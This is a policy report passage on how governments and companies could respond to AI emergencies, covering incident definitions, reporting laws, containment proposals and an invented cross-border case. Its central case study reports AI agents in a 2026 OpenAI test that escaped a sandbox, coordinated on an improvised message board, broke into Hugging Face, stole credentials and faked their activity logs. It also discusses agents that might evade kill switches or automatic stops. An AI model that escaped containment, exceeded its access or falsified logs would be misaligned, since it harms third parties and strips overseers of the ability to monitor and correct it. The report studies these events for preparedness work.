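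In the Gulf, Allen had the legal authority to order BP to stop the flow, but BP did not know how to, and the government could not have done it alone. His orders became more useful once Chu's scientists could judge whether BP's answers were sound. Without similar expertise, an official with full legal power over a software company could do little more than approve what its engineers proposed.

The law already made the polluter liable, so the response could begin without first settling who would pay. But the same law tied BP's penalty to the amount of oil spilled, which BP was in the best position to measure. The National Commission's staff suggested closer oversight where the company's interests diverge from the public's, as they did here, and more reliance on the company where the main difference is its greater expertise.

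Allen had raised the idea of an independent representative who would spend the company's money without owing a duty to its shareholders. He dropped it in his final report because he thought the existing rules were sound and people had misread the idea as a recommendation. Such a representative might have made the public less suspicious, but would still have depended on BP's robots to see the well. The flow estimates would probably have improved more if government scientists had had the right to put their own instruments at the wellhead from the first day. In a cyber incident, the closest equivalent is access to the company's logs of what its computers did, which the government usually can't see without the company's consent or a court order.

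## What plans and structures exist for AI emergencies?

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm and several organisations must act together within hours or days. The company that built the system will usually know the most about it, as BP did about its well. By December 2026 some governments had rules for reporting AI incidents, and the United States had held exercises. But officials and researchers disagreed about what an AI incident is, and therefore about who should report one and when.

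### What counts as an AI incident?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is working with two categories of AI incident, described in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), slides for a May 2026 NIST workshop. In the first, "AI under attack", someone compromises an AI system, for example by stealing a model (the trained program at its core) or tampering with its training data. The second, misuse or malfunction, covers harm that an AI system helps to cause, with examples ranging from a model that helps a criminal make a biological weapon to one that encourages a user's delusions. The slides suggest that this second category might cover only certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety.

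The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by experts from many countries, defines loss of control more narrowly, as when one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts this definition in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* because it limits planning to catastrophes.

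NIST's second category depends on harm, while loss of control depends on how hard it is to recover. If a medical chatbot's bad advice killed a patient, NIST would class that as a malfunction, but the owner could switch it off in a minute. An AI system that had copied itself onto thousands of computers might be out of control before it had hurt anyone, and so would not yet fit NIST's working definition, which requires that the system "caused harm".

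Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control more broadly in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research organisation RAND. They use the term for cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. They found that governments and companies had no common framework for analysing such events and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response.

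The cost of regaining control is a reasonable basis for planning but a poor one for raising the alarm, because nobody will know the cost in the first hours. Early estimates of the oil flow in the Gulf of Mexico were far too low, even though responders knew which well was leaking. Responders to an AI emergency may not know the source.

### Federal plans in the United States

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for adding AI to existing response plans. Under the plan, NIST is to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards, response frameworks and response teams' equipment cover AI. The equipment includes "fly-away kits" that a team can take to the site of an incident. The plan also calls for changing federal cybersecurity playbooks so that an agency's security chief consults its AI chief.

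By May 2026 NIST planned two workstreams, one to update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI and the other to produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction. Almost ten months after the Action Plan, NIST was still asking in its slides whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents differed from other kinds. Agencies could not yet turn to NIST for guidance on a malfunctioning AI system.

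In 2024, CISA held two tabletop exercises on attacks against AI, in which participants talked through their decisions in an imagined emergency. The first, in June, brought more than 50 experts from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia, and the second took place in San Francisco in September. CISA drew on both for a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies can share information about attacks on AI systems. Sharing is voluntary for companies. NIST took its working definition of an attack on AI from the playbook.

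If an AI incident were also a significant cyber incident, the lead agencies could form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, as they did for SolarWinds. Such a group would be less useful if someone had used an AI model to help make a pathogen, because health agencies would then have to lead much of the response.

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These steps should make each company better at controlling its own systems, but they do not settle how the six companies and the government would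 act together.

### Reports to the states

California's SB 53, a law on frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time), took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

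Reports under SB 53 go to the same state emergency office that was a partner in FIRESCOPE, so the office has decades of experience with ICS. The law has the office receive reports but does not put it in command of anything.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue a shorter deadline of 72 hours to report incidents, according to the news site The Paypers. Reports after three or fifteen days can help officials learn from an incident and warn other companies, but they will often come too late for officials to help contain it.

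The definition of an incident can delay a report more than the deadline does. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that both SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. If someone steals a model, for example, the developer generally does not have to report the theft in California until it has led to injury or other damage. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

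Gomez and colleagues also criticise SB 53's threshold for catastrophic harm: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion worth of property destroyed. These numbers are easy to apply, but a breach that caused real harm to 10,000 people could fall below both.

### Who could order a shutdown?

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, that would have required companies to maintain a kill switch for shutting down their models. SB 53 has no such requirement, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In Congress, Representatives Lieu and Moran have introduced a bill to require a kill switch for advanced AI systems. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that the idea has support from both parties and some of the industry, but that experts doubt anyone could turn off every AI system.

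Companies are building their own AI kill switches. But Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. A company's kill switch also would not shut down copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

A related proposal is to slow down AI development as a whole. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 asking the US government to create international tools for doing this if AI began to advance beyond human control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants the government to hold those tools. These tools might prevent an emergency, but they would do little to stop a system already causing harm.

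### Other countries

Australia has a national framework that assigns lead ministers and coordinating agencies for crises of every kind. Officials can also convene the National Coordination Mechanism, a meeting of federal and state governments and companies. They did this in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. They could presumably do the same in an AI emergency, but the meeting would need to include someone who understood the failed system.

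China revised its national emergency plan in 2025 and included AI among the risks officials should prepare for. In July 2026, the chair's statement from a conference China hosted in Shanghai called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI, along with international arrangements for managing a crisis.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) gives the broadest picture. It was written for an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. The report assesses 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and counts those with "relatively stable arrangements" for each task.

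| Task | Share of the 24 countries |
|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two thirds |
| Coordinating between agencies | More than half |
| Responding to incidents and reviewing them afterwards | About 40 per cent |
| Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders | Fewer than 30 per cent |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |

More than half of the countries assessed have some way for their agencies to coordinate, but only about six have an established way for those agencies to learn of an incident. The true position may be worse, because more than half of the countries have high incomes and the assessment relies on published arrangements. A government can set up a committee much faster than its members can learn to work together, just as American counties endorsed NIMS long before they used it fully. But some governments may have classified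 plans that the assessment could not count.

The United States and China have begun to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. The US announced the channel and a dialogue on AI after a summit in September 2026, Axios reported. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen that November, and President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The channel will be more useful if both governments decide beforehand which incidents they would report.

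### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

The best-documented AI incident of 2026 began inside OpenAI. The company was testing its models' hacking ability by running them as AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It had turned off some of their usual safeguards and placed them in a "sandbox", an isolated environment with no direct access to the internet. Many of the tasks were extremely hard, perhaps impossible. The agents got out of the sandbox and looked for the answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had improvised, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local's account of an outside investigation.

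The table follows the response, mostly as OpenAI's technical report describes it.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | The leaders of the later incident response did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the research network | On-call staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
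| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken over a server | They took it offline, told the software's maker the next day and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 11–16 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder in its systems | It removed the intruder, told law enforcement and published a disclosure |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of the disclosure | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
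| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised another alert at OpenAI | Responders began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had used | It contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies matched their evidence |

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, about eight weeks after its staff first saw agents on the message board and eight days after the intrusion ended. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal research model that did most of the hacking.

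Most of the delay happened inside one company. On 27 June the on-call staff knew that agents were using a server as a message board, but eight days later the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand its significance. They treated the takeover as a security fault, repaired it and let the tests resume. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, three days before they broke into Hugging Face.

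Hugging Face acted faster, although it did not know whose agents it was fighting. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, work that would usually take days. They first tried commercial models, which refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then switched to an open-weight model running on their own computers, and the company now advises others to have one vetted and ready before an incident. After the two companies made contact, OpenAI gave Hugging Face's defenders special access to its models.

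Each company led its own response, and neither's account describes a government agency in charge. OpenAI's teams reported to its executives, and it brought in lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The two companies found the connection partly because Hugging Face had published its disclosure four days earlier. Without that disclosure, OpenAI would probably still have found the stolen credentials, but might have taken longer to understand what the agents had done with them.

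California's 15-day reporting deadline never applied. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state emergency office said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured. The agents had faked parts of their activity logs, a possible case of a model deceiving its developer, but they did so during an evaluation, and the law excludes evaluations of this kind. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

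Outsiders can check only part of this account. OpenAI allowed two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how its agents behaved between 26 June and 13 July. Mission Local reports that the groups agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. The public record of OpenAI's decisions therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. That record includes facts that are embarrassing to the company, such as the advice on 27 June to let the test continue. California's attorney general has announced an investigation.

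The company says it will define severity levels for misbehaving models, set out how staff should escalate a warning, and name the teams that must take part in a response. It also says it will clarify who can decide to pause a system, isolate it, notify the people affected and approve its return to use. In July it already had an AI safety incident response plan, but it was not clear who had the authority to make these decisions.

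Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their agents had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. OpenAI has also described a case in which models reached the internet after an outside testing partner misconfigured its test environment. KQED notes that companies have no general duty to disclose such events publicly, so nobody knows how many there have been.

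Companies also plan for much larger emergencies. Curi reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. But the companies are mainly planning for a public and political revolt against AI, and much of the work is educating members of Congress. OpenAI says it also runs preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios and treats none of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

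### Proposals for raising the alarm

Somani and colleagues want governments and AI companies to agree on one definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Companies would set clear procedures for escalating warnings and practise them regularly. Governments would consider mandatory reporting and would give employees protected channels for raising concerns. Such a channel might have helped in May 2026, when one of OpenAI's teams had seen something that the people in charge of the response did not understand until July, but only if the team had recognised the danger.

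In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that each company define what counts as an incident before it releases a frontier model. The company would write a "national security case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that the model does not pose a national security risk. For instance, it might claim that the model cannot help someone without cybersecurity expertise find and exploit a serious software flaw. Any event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody.

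The company would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, investigate with access to the model, and require every relevant company to fix the weakness. Ortega bases these powers on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms.

If a 24-hour rule had covered the server takeover of 5 July, the government would have known about it by 6 July, five days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But Ortega's proposal covers models in public use, and an internal research model did most of the hacking. Ortega says companies could in principle write a national security case for internal use too. Companies would write the claims that define an incident, so they might be tempted to keep them vague.

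Gomez and colleagues ask which incidents one country should tell others about. Their eight criteria are a sequence of questions, including whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm is and whether containing it needs international help. Some events would go straight to the highest level even if nobody had been harmed. These include the theft of a model, AI help with a biological or nuclear weapon, and a developer's loss of control over its system. The precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

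The criteria also group related incidents, such as the sexual deepfakes that users of the Grok chatbot made without the consent of the people shown. A single image might seem too minor to report abroad, but users made about 6,700 an hour at the peak.

The researchers applied the criteria to ten cases. Five reached the highest level, two led to a lower-level alert, and three needed no international response. The researchers had designed the criteria and chosen the cases themselves, so the exercise is more useful for finding gaps than for showing that the method works. They report that the deepfake case reached the highest level even though it scored below "severe" in every category of harm. Two governments using the same criteria could therefore reach different answers.

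### Proposals for containing a system

Gruetzemacher's framework starts after people have already lost control of an AI system and does not cover detection or verification. It distinguishes accidental loss of control from adversarial loss of control, in which the system deliberately works against the people trying to stop it.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic stops that people set up in advance and can reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. For an adversarial system, the framework instead has officials authorise a planned series of increasingly strong measures, because the system may adapt to each one. Both approaches group measures into three classes by severity. The mildest isolate or stop a particular system, the next could shut down parts of a country's networks or computing, and the most severe could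 affect other countries and cause catastrophic damage themselves.

In both cases, responders contain the system, then remove the threat, and only then relax restrictions. OpenAI's first response in July shows why the order matters. Its staff closed the routes they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents' behaviour had not changed, and they found another way out within about a day.

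The same incident has features of both types. Nobody had designed the agents to coordinate across separate tests, which makes the incident look accidental, but they got around controls and faked logs, as an adversary would. Gruetzemacher accepts that some cases overlap. Responders would still have to choose between an automatic stop and a decision by officials, possibly before they knew which type they were facing.

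The four proposals mostly cover different stages of a response.

| Proposal | What starts the response | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | A threshold that governments and companies have yet to agree | The developer, under a procedure it has practised |
| Ortega | Any event that weakens the company's safety argument | The developer, which must tell a government agency within 24 hours |
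| Gomez and colleagues | Criteria that include some events without confirmed harm | A government that decides whether to involve other countries |
| Gruetzemacher | Loss of control that would be extremely costly to reverse | An automatic stop, or officials with national security powers |

These plans could be partly combined. A company could report to an agency under Ortega's rule, and the agency could then use the criteria from Gomez and colleagues to decide whether to call its counterparts abroad. Ortega's low threshold would be harder to combine with Gruetzemacher's stronger measures, since many events that weaken a safety argument would not justify closing a data centre.

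The strongest measures could do as much harm as the AI system they were meant to stop. A long power cut, for example, would endanger people who depend on medical equipment at home. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to invest beforehand in backup power, food supplies and stocks of medicine. These would be useful in other disasters too, and Gruetzemacher argues that officials would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew the public could get through it.

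## Would a common command structure work in an AI emergency?

None of the plans for AI emergencies names the people who would share a command post on the first day. One way to test ICS is to assign people to its positions for a particular emergency and see which decisions nobody has the authority to make. The case below uses real public bodies, but the company and events are invented.

### An invented case

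A company called Tarn sells AI agents that pay bills for other businesses. The agents run on the computers of three cloud providers, which rent out computing power. At nine one Friday morning in London, agents at hundreds of British firms start cancelling and resending payments. In response, banks' fraud checks hold up other payments too, and some people do not get their wages. By two in the afternoon, when offices open on the US east coast, the same thing is happening there. Some customers switch their agents off and later find them running again. The cause could be a faulty update, an attack, or something the agents are doing on their own.

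If the two countries set up one ICS organisation, they might fill the posts like this.

| Post | Who might fill it | First task |
|---|---|---|
| Unified command | The Bank of England and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for Britain, the Treasury Department and CISA for the United States, and Tarn | Agree on objectives |
| Operations chief | An incident manager from CISA, with a deputy from the NCSC | Direct three branches, for agents, cloud computing and payments |
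| Planning chief | An official from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models | Keep one count of agents running and payments held up |
| Logistics chief | A manager from the NCSC | Find telephones and computers with no link to Tarn |
| Finance chief | A US Treasury official | Record costs and claims |
| Safety officer | A payments specialist from the Federal Reserve | Stop any measure that would cut off hospitals or wages |
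| Public information officer | A Bank of England press officer, with an American deputy | Prepare one message for both countries |
| Liaison officer | A CISA official | Deal with banks, Tarn's customers and other AI companies |
| Investigations | The FBI and Britain's National Crime Agency | Find out whether there is an attacker |

Tarn has a seat in unified command for the same reason an oil company has one after a spill. Like BP, Tarn would gain from making the trouble look small, so the planning chief should also get figures from the cloud providers and banks.

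The cloud providers are harder to place in the command structure. Owning useful equipment does not entitle them to share command, so here each provider leads a group in the cloud computing branch. But only the providers can see everything that runs on their machines, and a provider that disagreed with the operations chief could decline to act.

The 14 main organisations are Tarn, the three cloud providers and, in each of the two countries, a payment operator, a financial authority, a cyber agency, an AI testing body and a police force. They would need 91 channels to communicate with one another directly, but only 14 to communicate through a single command post.

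Meeting at two o'clock London time, unified command might set these objectives for the first two hours:

1. By three o'clock, each cloud provider has counted Tarn's agents on its computers and saved their records.
2. By half past three, hospitals and employers with wages due that day have a way to pay that does not use the agents.
3. By four, payment operators in both countries refuse instructions from the agents.
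4. By four, the two governments have given the public the same advice.
5. Nobody restarts an agent until investigators have found the cause and unified command agrees that it is gone.

*SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, lists similar needs, including quarantine, preserved evidence, a manual fallback and continued service. The objectives also make sense whatever the cause, which matters in the first hours. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run four times with people playing the president's senior security advisers. In it, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the players learn that rogue AI agents were responsible. Until then, the response they favoured depended on whom they blamed. Preparing for conflict with China, for example, was incompatible with asking China to help lock down networks.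 But the players also identified steps worth taking whatever the cause, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting critical infrastructure.

Several decisions in the Tarn case have no clear owner.

| Decision | Who can act now | What is unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an AI emergency | Each government can call its own crisis meeting | An agreed threshold |
| Stop all of Tarn's agents | Tarn | Who could compel Tarn to do so in both countries |
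| Disconnect the agents from the cloud | Each provider, if its contracts allow | CISA can only advise companies. British regulators can direct suppliers that the finance ministry has designated as critical to finance, but the agents' other customers may fall outside that power |
| Choose which delayed payments go first | Each country's payment operators and financial authorities | Anyone who could rank British payments against American ones |
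| Settle a dispute between the two governments | Their leaders, by agreement | Anyone with the final say |
| Let the agents restart | Tarn and its customers | An outside body with a duty to check that the cause is gone |

Senior officials have already run into some of these gaps in exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which groups of 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals used an AI model that the government had funded to carry out a wave of cyberattacks. With no threshold for declaring a national crisis, the officials spent time debating whether they faced one instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks, and found international negotiations too slow.

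These exercises are useful for finding gaps, but they did not compare command structures. The researchers also chose the scenarios, and analysts outnumbered current and former officials in three of the four American groups.

### How the case compares with past emergencies

The Tarn case does badly on most of the conditions that mattered in earlier emergencies.

| Condition | In the Tarn case | Closest precedent |
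|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to hours, with no clear end | Cedar fire |
| Clear authority | Split between two countries and four companies | Louisiana after Katrina |
| Familiarity | Good among cyber staff, poor among AI researchers | Newcastle disease, at first |
| Capacity | Plenty of experts, mostly in companies | Deepwater Horizon |
| Trust | Some between the governments, little between rivals | Police and fire departments in New York in 2001 |

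The British government warns in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that a major incident with AI agents could unfold "quicker and wider" than those the government is designed to handle.

CNAS (2025), a security think tank in Washington, says that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies while the US government is "playing catch-up". Britain is better placed than most countries. Its AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical specialists, who were testing the latest models. But The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), a summary of a closed discussion among 36 experts, points out that such institutes have no enforcement powers. Regulators tend to have those powers but lack the institutes'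 expertise. In the Tarn case, the planning chief might understand the agents well but could not order anyone to stop them, while the Bank of England could give that order but might not understand the agents.

Payments are probably the best-prepared part of the case, because the financial authorities already know the payment operators. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think crises within one sector, such as finance, are easier to coordinate than broad disruption. If the same agents had caused trouble in a dozen industries at once, unified command would have had to find the right regulator for each.

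### What would carry over

The Incident Command System's use of common terms would be easy to borrow. Tarn, the cloud providers and the two governments could agree in advance that "isolate" means cutting an agent's connections and "stop" means switching it off. Without that agreement, one provider might wipe an agent's records while another was saving them.

Naming people for roles is also easy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends specifying how developers, platforms and the businesses that use their models hand work to one another, and who may take disruptive steps such as disabling an application. A company can assign a person to each step in an afternoon, but authorizing that person to shut down a profitable service at any hour takes longer, because executives have to be willing to accept the shutdown. A contact list takes even less effort, but someone has to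 call the numbers regularly to check that they still work.

Severity levels need more argument, but other fields have working examples. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites the nuclear industry's standard classification, which lets people in different countries interpret an incident without negotiating terms while it unfolds. Gomez and colleagues describe EU financial rules with measurable thresholds, including more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, two or more member states involved, and a cost above €100,000. Tarn's agents could pass the client threshold in the first hour, but not the duration threshold until Saturday. A scale for AI emergencies would therefore need thresholds that responders can check early.

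Joint planning would also work in an AI emergency if it ran faster. A planning period of 12 or 24 hours would be far too long. If the number of blocked payments doubled every hour, a plan that took six hours to prepare would be based on a count that was too low by a factor of 64. With a one-hour cycle, the count would be too low by a factor of two. People cannot hold full planning meetings every hour for long, so they would have to rely on a single shared document, as Google's engineers do, and a few decisions made in advance.

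A single commander across borders is much harder to arrange. A British official has no authority over an American company in the United States, and neither government is likely to give the other that power during a crisis. Two national command posts with the same objectives would be more realistic and would add little coordination work. The ten national bodies would each deal with their own country's post, the four companies would deal with both, and the posts would have a direct line to each other. That makes 19 channels (10 + 8 + 1), still far fewer than 91. Because the companies could receive conflicting instructions, the two operations chiefs would have to agree on any order to a company before it is sent.

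Organizing a response by territory also suits AI emergencies badly. A fire is in one place at a time, but The Future Society notes that a model built in one country can run in a second and do harm in a third. ICS allows for this inside the operations section, where the Tarn response would have a group for each type of work and no geographical divisions. But the law would remain territorial, so each order would need an official with power over the company that received it.

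### Four obstacles

Fire agencies could practise ICS on thousands of small fires, but an emergency like Tarn's may happen once in a career. However, Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as agents spread. Companies could then practise by using the same roles for small incidents. Major nuclear accidents are rarer still, yet The Future Society points out that the nuclear industry makes exercises mandatory and routine. Participants in its discussion thought that many AI response plans existed only on paper, and that staff had never trained on them or had forgotten the training.

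Handling small incidents would teach Tarn's engineers how to hand over command, but not how to work with a central bank or a rival company. To learn that, companies and governments would need to hold joint exercises and send the people who are actually on call.

Rival companies also have reasons not to share information. They have secrets to protect, they fear lawsuits, and antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Contracts often prevent them from sharing data with each other. The Future Society's participants proposed a safe harbour, a rule that would protect companies from antitrust action when they share safety-critical information. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

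Responders also need less information than the phrase "information sharing" suggests. *Thoughts*, a participant's notes on CISA's first AI tabletop exercise in 2024, calls the phrase too broad and recommends asking what each party lacks and what it would gain. In the Tarn case, the planning chief needs the number of agents running, their customers and the time of the last update, none of which requires Tarn to reveal how its model works. A narrow list like this, agreed beforehand with the lawyers, resolves most of the worry about secrecy. It does less to reduce liability, because customers could still sue Tarn, and it doesn't replace the income Tarn would lose by stopping its agents.

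An emergency may also move faster than people can respond. In the Tarn case, five hours pass before the first joint meeting, and the agents could do much more damage in that time. Tarn and the payment operators could agree in advance on a circuit-breaker that blocks the agents as soon as cancelled payments pass a set level, and the commanders would then decide what to do next. Gruetzemacher thinks that companies and governments could introduce such automatic stops now with fairly little political difficulty.

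The difficulty with automatic stops is false alarms. A circuit-breaker that checks once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If it wrongly trips once in every 100,000 checks, it will stop payments about five times a year, and Tarn's customers will soon ask for a higher threshold. Automatic stops would also work less well against agents that deliberately evade control, since the agents might learn to stay just below the threshold. In that case the people in charge would still be behind, though probably by less than if they had prepared nothing.

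The fourth obstacle is that responders may depend on the kind of system that has failed. They might use AI to search the records while Tarn's agents can access the same network or have altered those records, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Smith and colleagues' players wanted secure communications and backup systems for this reason. Some companies already sell them. SiliconANGLE's *CYGNVS launches command center for crises caused by a company's own AI* (2026) describes a product that keeps the response on a separate platform, much as security teams do after a ransomware attack.

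A product launch is not evidence that the platform works in a crisis, but separation is sensible. The logistics chief could keep a few clean computers and an AI model from a company other than Tarn, and the planning section could check a sample of the model's results by hand. Hugging Face's experience suggests that giving up AI altogether would be worse, because people would rarely have time to read everything themselves in this kind of emergency.

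### Three ways to organise a response

Governments could add AI to the disaster and cyber structures they already have. Wilkinson and colleagues make the broadest case for this, arguing that crises speed up existing institutions but rarely create new ones. After the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, technical experts who already had standing could coordinate informally, while in the COVID-19 pandemic the World Health Organization had no enforcement power. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. Their paper is mainly about what governments agree to after a crisis, so it is only indirect evidence about who should command during one.

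Britain is largely following this approach. Narayan said in October 2026 that the government was working with the NCSC, the AI Security Institute and the department responsible for digital policy on plans for responding to AI agents that cause serious harm. The plans were still at an early stage.

Existing cyber plans may bring in the wrong people. Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler argue in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that Australia treats a cyber incident as a breach of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. A chatbot that coaches someone to make a biological weapon breaches none of these. They therefore want a dedicated AI plan inside Australia's national crisis framework, and want AI companies and data centre operators to meet officials before a crisis. Participants in CISA's first AI exercise likewise told reporters that an attack on an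 AI system would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

A separate structure for AI emergencies would avoid the bad fit. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an early-warning and response system in which a coordinator in each country would assign response roles and write playbooks in advance. Existing agencies would first host it as a voluntary pilot. In the United States, these include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, which currently cannot require incident reports. Ortega's proposed agency would be a narrower version, covering only threats to national security.

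A new body could hire the right experts and give companies one number to call. But it would not have worked with the Bank of England or the payment operators before. In the Tarn case it would also have to agree with CISA and the Treasury on who led, so it could easily become another command post. Its staff might wait years for a major emergency, so they would need regular work on small incidents to stay in practice.

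The third way is to coordinate without command, as humanitarian agencies do. Under the cluster system, which aid organisations adopted in 2005, each kind of work has a lead agency, such as the World Health Organization for health and the World Food Programme for logistics. The lead calls meetings, tracks who is working where and looks for gaps, but it cannot give orders to the charities that attend. If nobody else fills a gap, the lead is supposed to fill it as the "provider of last resort", as far as money, access and security allow.

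The cluster system suits organisations that would refuse to serve under one another, but it can leave local groups out. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, many cluster meetings took place in English at a UN base, which made it hard for Haitian organisations to take part.

Mengesha favours coordination similar to clusters. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans in a registry, stating what each would do if certain things happened. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. In the Tarn case, this might have shown that all three cloud providers meant to wait for a request from Tarn before acting. Mengesha thinks this openness could improve coordination a great deal even without legal commitments. But companies prefer not to commit themselves in advance, so the proposal also includes incentives, such as a bond that a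 company would lose if it failed to follow its plan.

| Route | Who favours it | What it needs before an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Extend existing structures | Wilkinson and colleagues; the British government; Grundy and Sadler, with a dedicated AI plan | AI in the plans by name, a lead agency for each type of incident, and AI companies in the exercises |
| Build a separate structure | *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*; Ortega, for national security | A legal mandate, expert staff on call, regular work, and agreed limits with other agencies |
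| Coordinate without command | Mengesha, through shared plans | A lead for each task, regular meetings, common reports, and reasons for companies to keep their promises |

The routes differ mostly in how they would handle a refusal. If Tarn and the cloud providers all wanted to stop the agents, a cluster would probably be enough, and it would be the easiest of the three to set up across borders. If one provider refused, a cluster lead could ask again but not compel it. An existing regulator might have some power over the provider, at least in Britain, while a new agency would have only the powers its founding law gave it.

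A combination is therefore more promising than any single route. Each country could run its own response through the agencies that already deal with banks and cyberattacks, with advice from a small AI team. The two countries and the four companies could coordinate as a cluster. But no route would by itself give anyone in the United States clear authority to make a cloud provider disconnect a paying customer's agents. Congress would have to decide whether to create that power, how long an order could last and who would pay if an order turned out to be a mistake.
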